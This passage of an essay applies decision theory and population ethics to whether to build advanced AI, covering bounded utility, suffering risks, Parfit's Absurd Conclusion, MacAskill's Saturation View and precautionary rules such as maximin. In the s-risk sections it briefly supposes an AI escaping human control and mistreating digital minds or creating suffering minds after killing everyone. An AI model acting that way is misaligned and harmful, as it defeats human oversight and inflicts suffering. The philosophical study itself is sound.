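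The mathematician and economist Graciela Chichilnisky has a different objection, that limits on utility create a bias against preventing catastrophes. *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks* (Chichilnisky 2000) proves that if utility has both an upper and a lower limit, then whenever one option ranks above another, events below some probability cannot change that ranking. Suppose utility lies between 0 and 7, and one policy's expected utility is 0.1 higher than another's. Changing what happens in any event with a probability under 0.7 percent cannot reverse the ranking, because the change could shift the difference by at most 14 units times that probability.

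She proposes instead that expected utility be supplemented with a second term that gives weight to extreme events, however unlikely they are. An electricity company, for example, would try to maximise the power it expects to deliver while minimising the chance of a blackout.

The theorem is correct but less alarming than it sounds. The threshold is different for every pair of options, so there is no fixed probability below which bounded utility makes all risks irrelevant. If the two policies differed by only 0.00001, an event with a probability of one in a million could decide between them. Bounded utility does prevent a risk from outweighing every benefit no matter how unlikely the risk is, and most people would want that.

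### What happens to decisions when only the floor is missing

Someone whose utility has a ceiling but no floor is timid about gains and fanatical about losses. She would turn down infinite wealth to avoid a small risk of death, and would give up nearly everything she owns to avoid a one in 10^1,000,000 chance of total destitution. Few people would defend this combination, but the most common utility function in economics implies it whenever γ is above 1.

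It also makes her easy to exploit. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands $5 and threatens to cause an unimaginable amount of suffering if she refuses. She doubts that he can do it, but he can always threaten something worse, until the threat outweighs her doubts. If her utility has a floor, there is a limit to how bad any threat can be for her, and she can ignore one that is improbable enough.

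People also cannot use expected losses to rank several catastrophes if every one of those losses is infinite. Pindyck imagines twelve catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10 percent of output if it were the only one. People cannot spend 120 percent of their output, so they have to decide which dangers matter most.

The same difficulty arises in choosing whether to build AI. At γ = 2, any chance of a collapse in consumption with k = 1 gives an AI project an expected utility of minus infinity, so the probabilities stop mattering, as they do with Leben's infinite losses. Refusing AI also has an expected utility of minus infinity if a war or a pandemic could cause the same kind of collapse.

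Millner finds that every available policy can have an expected utility of minus infinity. When γ is 1 or more, any chance of zero consumption produces this result. In one of his examples, warming has a heavy tail that no affordable policy makes thinner, and damage grows with the square of the temperature. Every policy then has an expected utility of minus infinity if γ is above 1.5. One way to rank the policies anyway is to ignore temperatures above some cutoff, find the best policy, and then raise the cutoff indefinitely. If this method gives an answer in Millner's model, it is to spend all of today's consumption on prevention.

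Putting a floor under each person's utility does not always help either. Millner shows that a society's combined welfare can still fall without limit, because in some cases a tiny group of extremely risk-averse people dominates the total. The weight given to any one person's risk aversion therefore needs a limit too.

Applying Millner's cutoff method to AI shows how far a missing floor can distort a choice. Suppose an AI would give everyone infinite consumption but has a 1 percent chance of causing the collapse with k = 1. Without the AI, consumption stays at today's level, and other dangers have a 0.99 percent chance of causing the same collapse. At γ = 2, ignoring consumption below a trillionth of today's level, the AI is better by almost a full unit of utility. Lowering the cutoff towards zero eventually makes refusing the AI better, because the chance of collapse is 0.01 percentage points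 lower, but only once the calculation includes consumption of less than 10^−2,000 of today's level, which is far less than a single atom. With Jones's floor, expected utility is 6.95 with the AI and 5.97 without it.

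## Outcomes worse than extinction

The earlier comparisons gave extinction a value of zero and assumed that nothing is worse. The loss from extinction was then the good future it would prevent, so a limit on how good the future could be also limited the loss. But if billions of beings lived in constant agony, with nothing good to make up for it, that future would be worse than an empty one, by an amount that doesn't depend on how good the alternative could have been.

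The woman in the earlier example has a utility of 80 today and would have 100 with the best possible AI. If the worst that can happen is death, with a utility of zero, she should accept a risk of up to 20 percent. If the worst is a life of torment with a utility of −1,000, the highest acceptable risk falls to 1.8 percent, and at −1 million it falls to 0.002 percent. If there is no limit to how bad things can get, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, so suffering is the best candidate for a harm that could exceed every benefit of AI.

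### How AI could cause suffering on a vast scale

Researchers call these outcomes suffering risks, or s-risks. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, an introduction for the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses a 2016 definition of s-risks as events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". The guide sorts them by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing some other large goal. Agential s-risks come from beings who control many resources and intend to do harm. Natural s-risks arise without anyone's intervention, as wild animal suffering does.

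Factory farming is a present-day example of incidental harm. Nobody farms animals to hurt them, but tens of billions of them live in misery every year. In *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay published by Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill say they think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries.

They also describe how AI could repeat the pattern. If some software comes to have experiences, these digital minds will probably far outnumber people, and the law may treat them like today's software, as property that owners can use as they like. An AI system that had escaped human control might treat them no better. An example of agential harm would be a dictator who uses AI to torture digital copies of his enemies for as long as the computers run.

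Most disasters that people fear from AI are not s-risks. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples that don't qualify: an AI that kills everyone, and an AI that keeps people as pets, limiting their growth without causing them immense suffering. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely s-risks are. In a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says the essays under discussion left out futures with negative value to keep the argument focused, not because he or MacAskill thinks them "very unlikely in absolute terms".

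### A ceiling on happiness without a floor on suffering

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) examined the view that the value of happy lives has a limit but the badness of suffering does not. He wanted to avoid what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. This view avoids it by holding that, in any one period, extra happy lives add less and less value and the total never passes a ceiling. Parfit thought most people who accept this view would say that today's population has already reached the ceiling.

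Parfit then asked whether the badness of suffering could level off in the same way, and imagined two hells. In one, ten innocent people each suffer great agony for fifty years. In the other, ten million innocent people suffer just as badly for fifty years minus a day. If the badness levelled off early enough, the millions of extra victims would hardly matter. Parfit found this much harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion. He held that each additional person in agony is equally bad, however many others are suffering.

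If the value that happy lives can add in any period is limited, but the value that miserable lives can subtract is not, the result is what he called the Absurd Conclusion. Suppose that for every ten billion people with excellent lives, one person has a disease so painful that his life is worse than nothing. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that happy lives can add at most 100 units of value in any century, that ten billion of them reach that limit, and that each miserable life subtracts 1 unit.

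If a thousand such groups live one after another, each in its own century, every century is worth 99 and the total is 99,000. If they all live in the same century, on a thousand planets, the happy lives are still worth only 100, the miserable lives subtract 1,000, and the total is −900. The same people live the same lives in both cases, yet the first future is wonderful and the second is worse than if none of them had existed. Parfit could not believe this, and since he was unwilling to limit the badness of suffering, he gave up the limit on the value of happiness.

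Beard and Kaczmarek argue in *On Theory X and What Matters Most* that applying a single ceiling to the whole of history, instead of one to each century, only replaces one absurdity with another. The thousand groups would be worth −900 whenever they lived. The first group would still be worth 99, but each identical group added to it would make the world worse, until repetition alone had turned a very good world into a very bad one. Some people would accept this on the grounds that nothing that happens to other people can make up for a life of agony, so a thousand such lives are a thousand times as bad as one. But someone who reasons this way should also object to the first group, which the single ceiling still counts as good.

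Giving up the ceiling brings back the Repugnant Conclusion, and Parfit's other ways of avoiding it had problems too. He considered the view that lives below some level of quality add no value, even if they are worth living, which would make a future with ten billion such lives for every miserable one worse than no future at all. Beard and Kaczmarek report that he later settled on what he called the Simple View, that every life worth living adds value and that this value never diminishes.

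Parfit's argument is about the value of a whole population, so it doesn't affect the limit on one person's welfare in Jones's model. But anyone who thinks that AI's total benefits are bounded, while the suffering it could cause is not, has to accept an upper limit on the value of a population, which Parfit gave up.

### Adding up good and bad

*No Easy Eutopia* is about how hard it would be to reach a future with at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. Many people would say it should be easy. A hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people living around our sun, which the essay calls "common-sense utopia", sounds nearly as good as things could get. That judgement implies a fairly low ceiling on value. The ceiling must also apply to the difference humanity makes, because Tarsney and Thomas showed that a ceiling on the value of the whole universe would have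 little effect if the universe holds many other civilisations.

The implications of such a ceiling depend on how one combines good and bad. Separate aggregation applies the ceiling to total good and a corresponding limit to total bad, then subtracts the bad from the good. Joint aggregation subtracts first, then applies the ceiling to the balance.

Suppose that x flourishing star systems are worth 100x/(1 + x), so one is worth 50 and no number of them is worth more than 100. Suppose also that x star systems full of suffering are as bad as x flourishing ones are good. With joint aggregation, ten good systems and one bad one are worth the same as nine good ones, or 90. With separate aggregation, they are worth 91 − 50, or 41. Five good systems with no bad ones are worth 83 by either method, so the future with a bad system is better under joint aggregation but worse under separate aggregation.

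The gap between separate and joint aggregation becomes extreme at the largest scale. Humanity could in principle reach about 10²² stars. Suppose people settled all of them and used one part in 10²² of their resources for bad things instead of good. The same fraction of the world's present wealth would be about four millionths of a cent, but here it amounts to a star system of suffering. This future is worth almost exactly 100 with joint aggregation, but only 100 − 50 = 50 with separate aggregation, no more than a single flourishing star system. If the badness of suffering never levels off and each bad system subtracts 100, the future is worth 0 with separate aggregation, no better than extinction.

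The next table uses the same formulas for a civilisation that puts one millionth of its resources to bad use.

| Size, in star systems | Separate aggregation, with a floor | Separate aggregation, no floor | Joint aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| 1 million | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 0.1 | −99,900 | 100 |

If good and bad things are added up separately, growth helps at first and then does harm, because the value of the good things reaches its upper limit long before the disvalue of the bad things levels off. If that disvalue has no limit, Parfit's problem arises again at the scale of star systems.

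The figure of one part in 10²² depends on a ceiling so low that one star system gets halfway to it. But even if it took a billion flourishing star systems to get halfway, one part in 10¹³ would be enough to halve the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that a higher ceiling makes the view work more like one with no ceiling, and also weakens the case for it, which was that a modest utopia seemed nearly perfect.

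Joint aggregation avoids this sensitivity but has a strange consequence. A million galaxies of torment and a million flourishing galaxies cancel out to a value of zero. Adding one flourishing star system would then raise the value to 50, halfway to the best possible future. It is hard to believe that so small an addition could matter so much when a million galaxies of torment remain.

A floor on how bad a world can be causes problems under either method of aggregation. In a world already close to the floor, separate aggregation would justify adding any amount of suffering for a small good. Joint aggregation would justify a coin flip between vastly more suffering and just enough good to cancel the existing suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the least implausible kind of limited view may be separate aggregation with no meaningful floor. On that view, benefits are bounded but harms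 effectively are not, and someone who accepts it should care about almost nothing except preventing future suffering.

### How to weigh the moral views against one another

Most people who think about these questions remain unsure which view is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the difficulty with someone who is equally inclined towards a view with no limits on value, a view with both a ceiling and a floor, and a view with a ceiling only. She has to choose between two strategies:

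- The cautious strategy has a 90 percent chance of the modest utopia, a 5 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 5 percent chance of extinction.
- The ambitious strategy has a 70 percent chance of the best feasible future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of the worst feasible future.

The table gives their illustrative values for each outcome, and its last two columns give the expected values that follow.

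| Moral view | Worst future | Extinction | Modest utopia | Best future | Cautious strategy | Ambitious strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling and floor | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.77 | −999.3 |

Averaging over the three views gives 0.53 for caution and −333 for ambition, which makes the ambitious strategy far worse than extinction. But these averages depend on an arbitrary choice of units. The table gives the best future a value of 1 on every view, which assumes that it is better than extinction by the same amount on all three. One could just as well assume that some other difference in value is the same on all three.

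| What the views agree on | Cautious strategy | Ambitious strategy |
|---|---|---|
| How much better the best future is than extinction | 0.53 | −333 |
| How much worse the worst future is than extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| The distance from the worst future to the best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Suffering, for the two views without a floor, and happiness, for the two with a ceiling | 167 | 1,667 |

Each row uses different units, so values can only be compared within a row. Caution does better in the top row, and ambition does better in the other three. Another method, which scales each view by how widely its values vary across possible outcomes, puts caution only slightly ahead.

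The last row needs some explanation. Suffering adds up forever on both the view with no limits and the view with only a ceiling, so it is natural to give the worst future the same value on both, −10,000. Happiness works the same way on the two views with a ceiling, so the best future should be worth 1 on both. On the view with no limits, however, the best future is as good as the worst is bad, so it is worth 10,000, and that view dominates the average.

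Moorhouse and MacAskill have a good argument against the top row. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under the top row's method, someone who learned this would have to cut the weight of the unlimited view by a factor of a billion when judging options of a fixed size, even though the discovery didn't make that view less plausible. The method is also very sensitive to improbable views. If she gave the ceiling-only view a probability of one in 5,000 and split the rest evenly, the method would still favour the cautious strategy.

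The method in the last row is almost as lopsided. If the other two views split the remaining probability equally, the ambitious strategy wins whenever the view with no limits has a probability above about 8 percent. Moorhouse and MacAskill lean towards giving unlimited views the most influence when every option is better than extinction, but they draw no firm conclusion. As a counterargument, they mention that someone with an unlimited view might trade away her influence in this world, because she would most want influence in worlds where people could create far more value than they can here.

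Evidence about AI cannot settle which row to use. A person can accept all the probabilities and still reverse her choice by changing the units. The probabilities also matter, since even in the top row, ambition would be the better choice if the chance of the worst future fell below about one in 20,000 and the chance of extinction rose by the same amount.

### The Saturation View

MacAskill has since proposed a theory with a different kind of ceiling in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that came out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He starts from the idea that, on the total view, the best use of resources may be to create endless copies of whichever being produces the most wellbeing from them. He finds such a future impoverished and thinks variety is good in itself.

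In MacAskill's theory, there is a limit to how much value similar experiences can add together. Suppose each kind of happy experience can add at most 100 units. A billion copies of one blissful experience would then be worth less than 100, while ten very different kinds could together be worth almost 1,000. The full theory replaces separate kinds with a continuous space, in which each experience reduces the value that similar ones can add, and the total value of happiness is limited. MacAskill subtracts the total for suffering from the total for happiness, which makes this a form of separate aggregation.

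He considers three ways to treat suffering:

- Suffering adds up without limit, as on the total view.
- Suffering levels off too, and the floor is as far below zero as the ceiling is above it.
- Suffering levels off, but the floor is further from zero than the ceiling.

Without a floor, the theory is fanatical about suffering. Suppose happiness can be worth at most 100. One option is certain to produce suffering worth −1 million. The other has a one-in-a-billion chance of suffering worth −10¹⁶ and otherwise leads to the best possible world. The expected value of the second option is about −10 million, so the certain suffering counts as better on this theory. MacAskill points out that an enormous number of lives only slightly worse than nothing would have the same effect. He designed the theory partly to avoid such conclusions.

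With a floor, the theory has what he calls the "cheap suffering" problem. Suppose S units of similar suffering have a badness of 1,000 × S/(S + 1,000), which can never exceed 1,000. If a world already contains a billion units, a second billion adds only 0.0005 to the badness. Creating one life worth 0.001 would then justify creating a billion more units of suffering.

If the lower limit on value is further from zero than the upper limit, this is rarer, but then some amount of sufficiently varied suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness could make up for it. MacAskill isn't sure whether that is a flaw.

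He calls his theory's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it, but replies that every theory with a floor has the same problem if people maximise expected value. Suppose someone thinks the universe is equally likely to be empty or full of suffering. She can do nothing, or she can act and create one barely happy life if the universe is empty, but a trillion miserable lives if it is full of suffering. If there is a floor, the trillion lives barely worsen a universe already near it, so she should act. This fairly defends the theory against rivals that also have floors, but it gives no reason to believe in a floor.

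MacAskill also suggests that additional suffering would count for very little only in worlds with astronomical numbers of near-identical victims, where our intuitions may be unreliable, but that holds only if the universe is small enough. A reader of MacAskill's replies to comments points out that an infinite and varied universe would already contain every kind of experience infinitely many times. MacAskill concedes in the draft that we may well live in such a universe, and suggests a refinement in which one more happy experience still makes an infinitesimal difference. If the badness of suffering levels off too, one more torture would also make at most an infinitesimal difference, so additional suffering would normally count for very little.

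In the forum discussion of the draft, Tobias Häberli also objects that torture is just as bad for the victim even if someone else has already suffered in the same way. He adds that the value of our actions would depend on the experiences of distant aliens, which we can never find out. *The Reified Referent*, a response from someone more concerned with suffering than happiness, denies that a change can make the world better if no individual gains from it. In *Optimization and its Discontents*, the Cosmos Institute objects that MacAskill chose the mathematics to fit his moral intuitions. MacAskill admits this, but most theories in population ethics have been tested against intuitions in much the same way.

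Other critics doubt that variety makes suffering worse. MacAskill imagines one hell in which every victim suffers a different torture and another in which everyone suffers the worst of those tortures. He has a weak intuition that the varied hell is worse. A commenter on the forum who considered a similar choice did not share this intuition and wrote that he just wanted less suffering. MacAskill replies that one could treat all suffering as a single kind, so that its variety would not matter. That answers the objection, but if there is a limit to how bad things can get, it worsens the problem that additional suffering counts for too little, because any suffering anywhere would then reduce the badness of all other suffering.

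### Whether the worst experiences outweigh the best

Someone who rejects ceilings and floors might still think that suffering can be worse than happiness can be good. In a forum reply to a critic, MacAskill notes that he argued in *What We Owe the Future* that the worst possible world is much further below zero than the best is above it. He holds that, on a range of moral views, a unit of pain should count for more than a unit of pleasure. He still thought the future would probably be good on balance, because he expected very good futures to be much more likely than very bad ones.

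Evolution may explain why the worst pains seem so extreme. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few seconds, but it can rarely gain as much in that time, so strong pain was more useful than equally strong pleasure. This reasoning would not apply to digital minds that engineers designed from scratch. For those, there is no obvious reason why intense pleasure should be harder to produce than intense pain.

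*No Easy Eutopia* gives some reasons to think the best experiences could also be far better than ordinary ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described moments before his epileptic seizures as worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that both men were exaggerating. They also cite a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey suggests a long tail of extreme experiences, but it doesn't suggest that the tail is longer for pain than for pleasure.

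It is also unclear what a unit of pain or pleasure is. In the discussion below MacAskill's reply, one reader suggests comparing a starving person whose life satisfaction rises from 1 to 2 out of 10 with a contented person who goes from 9 to 10. Most people would help the starving person first. Another reader asks how anyone could know whether that is because they care more about suffering or because the step from 1 to 2 is bigger. The distinction may not matter much for decisions, because people need an exchange rate, meaning how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering.

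If a unit of resources can produce as much badness as goodness, a future is better than nothing as long as less than half of its resources go to producing suffering. If it can produce ten times as much badness as goodness, the share has to be below about 9 percent, and if it can produce a thousand times as much, below 0.1 percent. Even the largest of these ratios doesn't make the harm unbounded, because if resources and the ratio are both finite, there is a worst feasible future as well as a best one.

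Magnus Vinding goes further and argues that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. In his *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, he notes that the view MacAskill favoured at the time implied that enough lives barely worth living could compensate for any number of hellish ones. MacAskill considered this the strongest objection to the view.

MacAskill replies that Vinding's position also leads to absurd choices. If preventing one miserable life matters more than any amount of bliss, then preventing a one-in-10³⁶ chance of such a life should matter more than a trillion lives of bliss. Vinding answers that the example mixes a question about value with a question about tiny probabilities. He would remove the probabilities and compare a lifetime of the most extreme torture with 10⁴⁸ blissful lives, and he thinks it reasonable to prevent the torture.

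Vinding is right that these are separate questions, and many people share his judgement about the torture. But every real choice, including whether to build AI, involves small probabilities. Someone who gives suffering this kind of priority therefore needs a rule for ignoring remote risks, or she must oppose almost anything that could lead to one more miserable life.

### When extinction would be the better outcome

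If happiness has a ceiling but suffering has no floor, human extinction can be preferable to survival. In the example of the three views, the best future is then worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000. If survival could lead only to those two futures, it would be worse than extinction whenever the chance of the worst one was above one in 10,001. With no ceiling, or with both a ceiling and a floor, the break-even chance in the same example is one half.

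Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this as a reason to doubt such views. They find it strange that the most plausible view on which a great future is easy to reach, joint aggregation with a low ceiling, is also unusually likely to favour extinction. But someone who finds the premises convincing could equally conclude that survival is more dangerous than most people think.

Another answer is that ranking outcomes is different from deciding what anyone may do. A person could believe that an empty universe would be better than a risky one and also believe that it is wrong to kill people or gamble with their lives. This answer avoids the most alarming conclusion, that people may cause extinction, but it doesn't avoid the conclusion that she should be relieved if an asteroid ended humanity tomorrow.

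Extinction might not prevent the suffering either. Moorhouse and MacAskill note in a footnote that aliens might settle our part of the universe if we do not, and might be more likely to fill it with misery. An AI that killed everyone could also go on to create huge numbers of suffering minds, because it would still control the Earth's resources and nobody would be left to stop it.

Extinction is a poor way to avoid the worst futures, even on the view that most favours it. Suppose the chance of the worst future is 0.02 percent and the best future is otherwise certain. Survival is then worth about −1, so extinction would be an improvement of 1. Reducing the chance to 0.005 percent would raise the value of survival to about 0.5, an improvement of 1.5. Someone with this view therefore has more reason to work on preventing s-risks than to hope for extinction, if that work can reduce the chance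 enough.

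## When the asymmetry justifies a rule of caution

Most of the calculations so far have needed a probability of disaster, even if only an invented one. Some people doubt that anyone can estimate this probability for advanced AI, and would rather use a rule that doesn't require it. The best-known such rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Following maximin means choosing the second, which seems sensible if nobody knows the odds. But suppose the chance of the bullet is one in 10 million. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, that risk costs only about $1, so the first option is better, yet following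 maximin still means choosing the second.

### Rawls's conditions

The philosopher John Rawls used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would occupy in it. He accepted that the rule is a poor guide to most decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thought it reasonable under three conditions:

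- People have no reliable way to estimate the probabilities.
- They care little about gaining more than the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they could not accept.

If benefits saturate, we would expect little interest in further gains. But Rawls also requires the cautious option to guarantee that people reach the level at which further gains stop mattering much.

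Rawls later said that unreliable probabilities play only a minor role in his argument. The formula for the highest acceptable risk, G/(G + L), suggests why. Someone who could gain 1 unit of utility and lose 999 should refuse any risk above 0.1 percent, so she barely needs to know what the risk is. Someone who could gain 20 and lose 80 should accept any risk up to 20 percent, so she needs a better estimate. When people care little about the gains, maximin and expected utility therefore lead to the same choice unless the risk is tiny.

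The economist John Harsanyi objected that people who know nothing about the probabilities should treat every outcome as equally likely. Sunstein finds this arbitrary, and AI illustrates the problem. If the possible outcomes are extinction and abundance, the rule gives extinction a probability of one half. Adding a third outcome, in which AI changes little, lowers that probability to one third without any new evidence.

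### Precautionary principles

In a 2006 essay, Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into a "core precautionary principle", under which people should avoid the worst case whenever the conditions hold. He added that the threat must be realistic, because otherwise anyone could block any proposal by imagining a disaster it might cause. Jeroen Hopster, who writes about decisions under climate uncertainty, notes that scholars of precaution seem to agree on this requirement but on little else.

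Climate change was one of Gardiner's (2004) main cases. He argued that some possible outcomes are catastrophic, that the probabilities of abrupt change are unknown, and that stabilising emissions would cost only about 2 percent of world output. He quoted the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that a permanent loss of that size would delay a doubling of American incomes from 2060 to 2062. People would plausibly care little about those two years. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies that a handful of practices from navigation match our judgements about precaution better than Gardiner's single rule does.

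Sunstein has proposed separate principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm pay for an "option", spending something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three reasons for special precautions against the worst case. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. Sometimes nobody can assign a probability at all. The first two are reasons to calculate expected utility properly and act on it, and only the third is a reason to abandon it.

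In his 2024 essay, Sunstein argues that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule is not too burdensome. To apply these tests, people need to know roughly how good or bad each outcome is, but not how likely it is.

Taleb and colleagues base their rule on how harm spreads. They would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis when damage stays local, because people can recover and learn from it. When damage could spread through a whole system and destroy it irreversibly, they would forbid the action unless its backers can show with near-certainty that it is safe. They would allow small-scale nuclear power because, although an accident can be terrible, researchers have studied the danger closely and the small scale keeps it local. They would severely limit genetically modified crops because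 these can crossbreed with wild plants, and nobody can then separate them.

By this test, AI looks more like the crops. Copies of a single model run all over the world, so they can all fail in the same way, and a company that has published a model's weights cannot take them back. But the comparison also casts some doubt on the test, because Sunstein remarks that modified crops and nuclear power, once standard examples of technologies that called for maximin, now "look badly out of date".

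Taleb and his co-authors give two arguments for avoiding ruin no matter what people must give up to do so. One is that small risks of ruin add up if people keep taking them. That is a good argument against taking such risks repeatedly, but a weaker one against taking a single risk that would make later ones unnecessary.

Their other argument is the popular asymmetry between bounded benefits and unbounded harms, stated without qualification. They measure harm by adding up destruction over all the time it lasts, so permanent destruction counts as infinitely bad, while potential gains are "necessarily finite". But the same method would make a permanent cure for malaria infinitely good. The only part of their case that holds up is the distinction between mistakes people can learn from and those nobody survives.

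Governments have mostly adopted weaker principles. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against damage that could be serious or irreversible. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that precaution is now a general principle of international law and, together with the human right to life, obliges states to act against the risk of extinction from AI. They cite the small island states that refused in 1991 to wait for proof of man-made climate change because "the proof, we fear, will kill us".

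Their legal claim is open to dispute. Druzin and his co-authors acknowledge that some scholars confine the principle to the environment, and that a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had settled its status. They also describe a duty to regulate AI, which is much less demanding than a duty to stop building it. A government could accept that duty and still weigh benefits against risks, since the Rio wording requires only measures that are worth their cost.

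### Whether anyone can estimate the probabilities

Experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 38 percent of computer scientists put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more. Sunstein asks whether the right figure for horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and sees no basis for choosing.

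He also thinks total ignorance is rare, and that regulators can usually give at least a range. A range is sometimes enough to make a decision. In Jones's model at γ = 2, the average American should accept up to a 14 percent risk of extinction in return for infinite consumption. If she is confident that the risk is between 1 and 5 percent, she should accept, and if it is between 20 and 60 percent, she should refuse. Only a range that includes 14 percent, such as 2 to 30 percent, leaves the decision open. Under maximin, she would refuse in all three cases, even when she is confident that the risk is between 1 and 5 percent.

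A person can also favour caution because they think worse outcomes deserve extra weight, even when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this view from pessimism about unknown probabilities. Better forecasts could remove caution based on that pessimism, but not caution based on the extra weight.

### Who has a secure minimum today

It is much harder to claim that people would care little about the gains from AI than about the 2 percent of output in Gardiner's example. At γ = 2, the average American would lose about 0.02 units of utility if her consumption fell by 2 percent. By giving up infinite consumption, she would forgo 1 unit, about fifty times as much, even though γ = 2 is one of the more cautious assumptions.

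The person most likely to have a secure minimum is a healthy, prosperous young adult in a peaceful country. She has most of what money can buy and several decades to enjoy it. But O'Neill and colleagues point out that billions of people cannot meet their essential needs. A man with incurable cancer has no acceptable minimum to protect either, however rich he is. If ageing counts as a disease, as it does in Bostrom's comparison with surgery, then nobody has an acceptable minimum, including the healthy young adult.

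Rawls suggested that people choose a society as if an enemy were going to assign them their place in it. In a world without advanced AI, the enemy could assign someone the place of a child dying of a disease that AI might have cured. In a world where AI causes extinction, that child dies along with everyone else. Extinction is far worse for humanity, but the worst position for any one person may be about equally bad in both worlds, so Rawls's method does not clearly favour refusing AI.

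One way to rescue the argument is to reinterpret what it means to care little about gains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes Aldred's proposal that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. Someone could then care a great deal about a cure for cancer and still refuse to risk extinction for it. But this version no longer relies on saturation and, like Vinding's view of extreme suffering, it needs a rule for ignoring remote risks.

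### When refusing AI could also end in disaster

Extinction is clearly unacceptable, but that supports maximin's case against AI only if the worst outcome of refusing AI is less bad. The table uses the woman from the earlier gamble, who has a utility of 80 today and would have 98 with a successful AI.

| Option | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Build AI | 98 | 0 |
| Refuse AI, in a world with no other dangers | 80 | 80 |
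| Refuse AI, in a world where a pandemic or a war could kill everyone | 80 | 0 |

If AI is the only thing that could kill everyone, maximin rules out building it. If something else could also kill everyone, the worst outcomes with and without AI are equal, so maximin favors neither choice. Sunstein thinks that when two options have similar worst cases, people should choose the one with a much better best case, which here means building AI.

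A rule meant to avoid arguments about probability therefore depends on one. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic could exclude extinction by pandemic, but only if someone judges it too unlikely to count. If it does count, the natural next question is which option makes extinction less likely, and maximin provides no way to answer it.

The tie would also disappear if AI could lead to something worse than extinction, such as vast suffering. Maximin would then favour refusing AI, unless people could bring about an equally terrible outcome without it.

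### The people whom caution would harm

The main objection to a rule of caution is that advanced AI might have saved people who will die without it. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst case would sacrifice "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety.

Taleb and his co-authors faced a similar objection, that genetically modified crops might feed the hungry. They compare this argument to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They argue that bad economic policy causes hunger, and that the maize Americans burn as fuel could feed two thirds of a billion people. They suggest ordinary vitamin supplements in food as an alternative to a modified rice that might reduce vitamin deficiency.

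This reply works when a safer remedy exists. It works fairly well for poverty, since poor countries could become many times richer with technology that rich countries already use, but badly for ageing and many cancers, which nobody can yet cure. Anyone who gives this reply about AI has to show that narrower systems or ordinary research could find cures, or accept that some people will die who could have been saved.

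They also respond to the claim that AI would protect humanity from other catastrophes. They think using a new technology to fight a danger tends to create new dangers, so it is usually wiser to remove the cause of the original one. For engineered pandemics, that would mean restricting the most dangerous laboratory work instead of building a superintelligence to defend against its products. This seems right where governments can agree on and enforce restrictions. But if governments can't do that for laboratories, it is unclear why they could do it for AI.

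Another reply is that caution need not be permanent. In the earlier gamble, with a 10 percent risk of death, building AI at once gave the woman an expected utility of 88.2. If she could give up 2 units of utility to wait for research that would show for certain whether the AI is deadly, she could build it only if it is safe, and her expected utility would be 94.2. Sunstein recommends this kind of option for irreversible harms. If the research reveals nothing and she builds the AI anyway, she has lost only the 2 units.

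Waiting also brings an irreversible loss for anyone who dies during the delay, so irreversibility alone can't justify it. The stronger reason to delay is that other people will still be alive to benefit from AI later, whereas extinction would leave no one.

Another rule, minimax regret, takes account of the people harmed by caution without using probabilities. It compares each outcome with the best that a person could have had in the same circumstances, and chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. The table shows how the rule applies to the woman and to a destitute man with a utility of 10, assuming that a safe AI would bring both to a utility of 98.

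| Person | Regret if they refuse an AI that was safe | Regret if they build an AI that was deadly | Maximin | Minimax regret |
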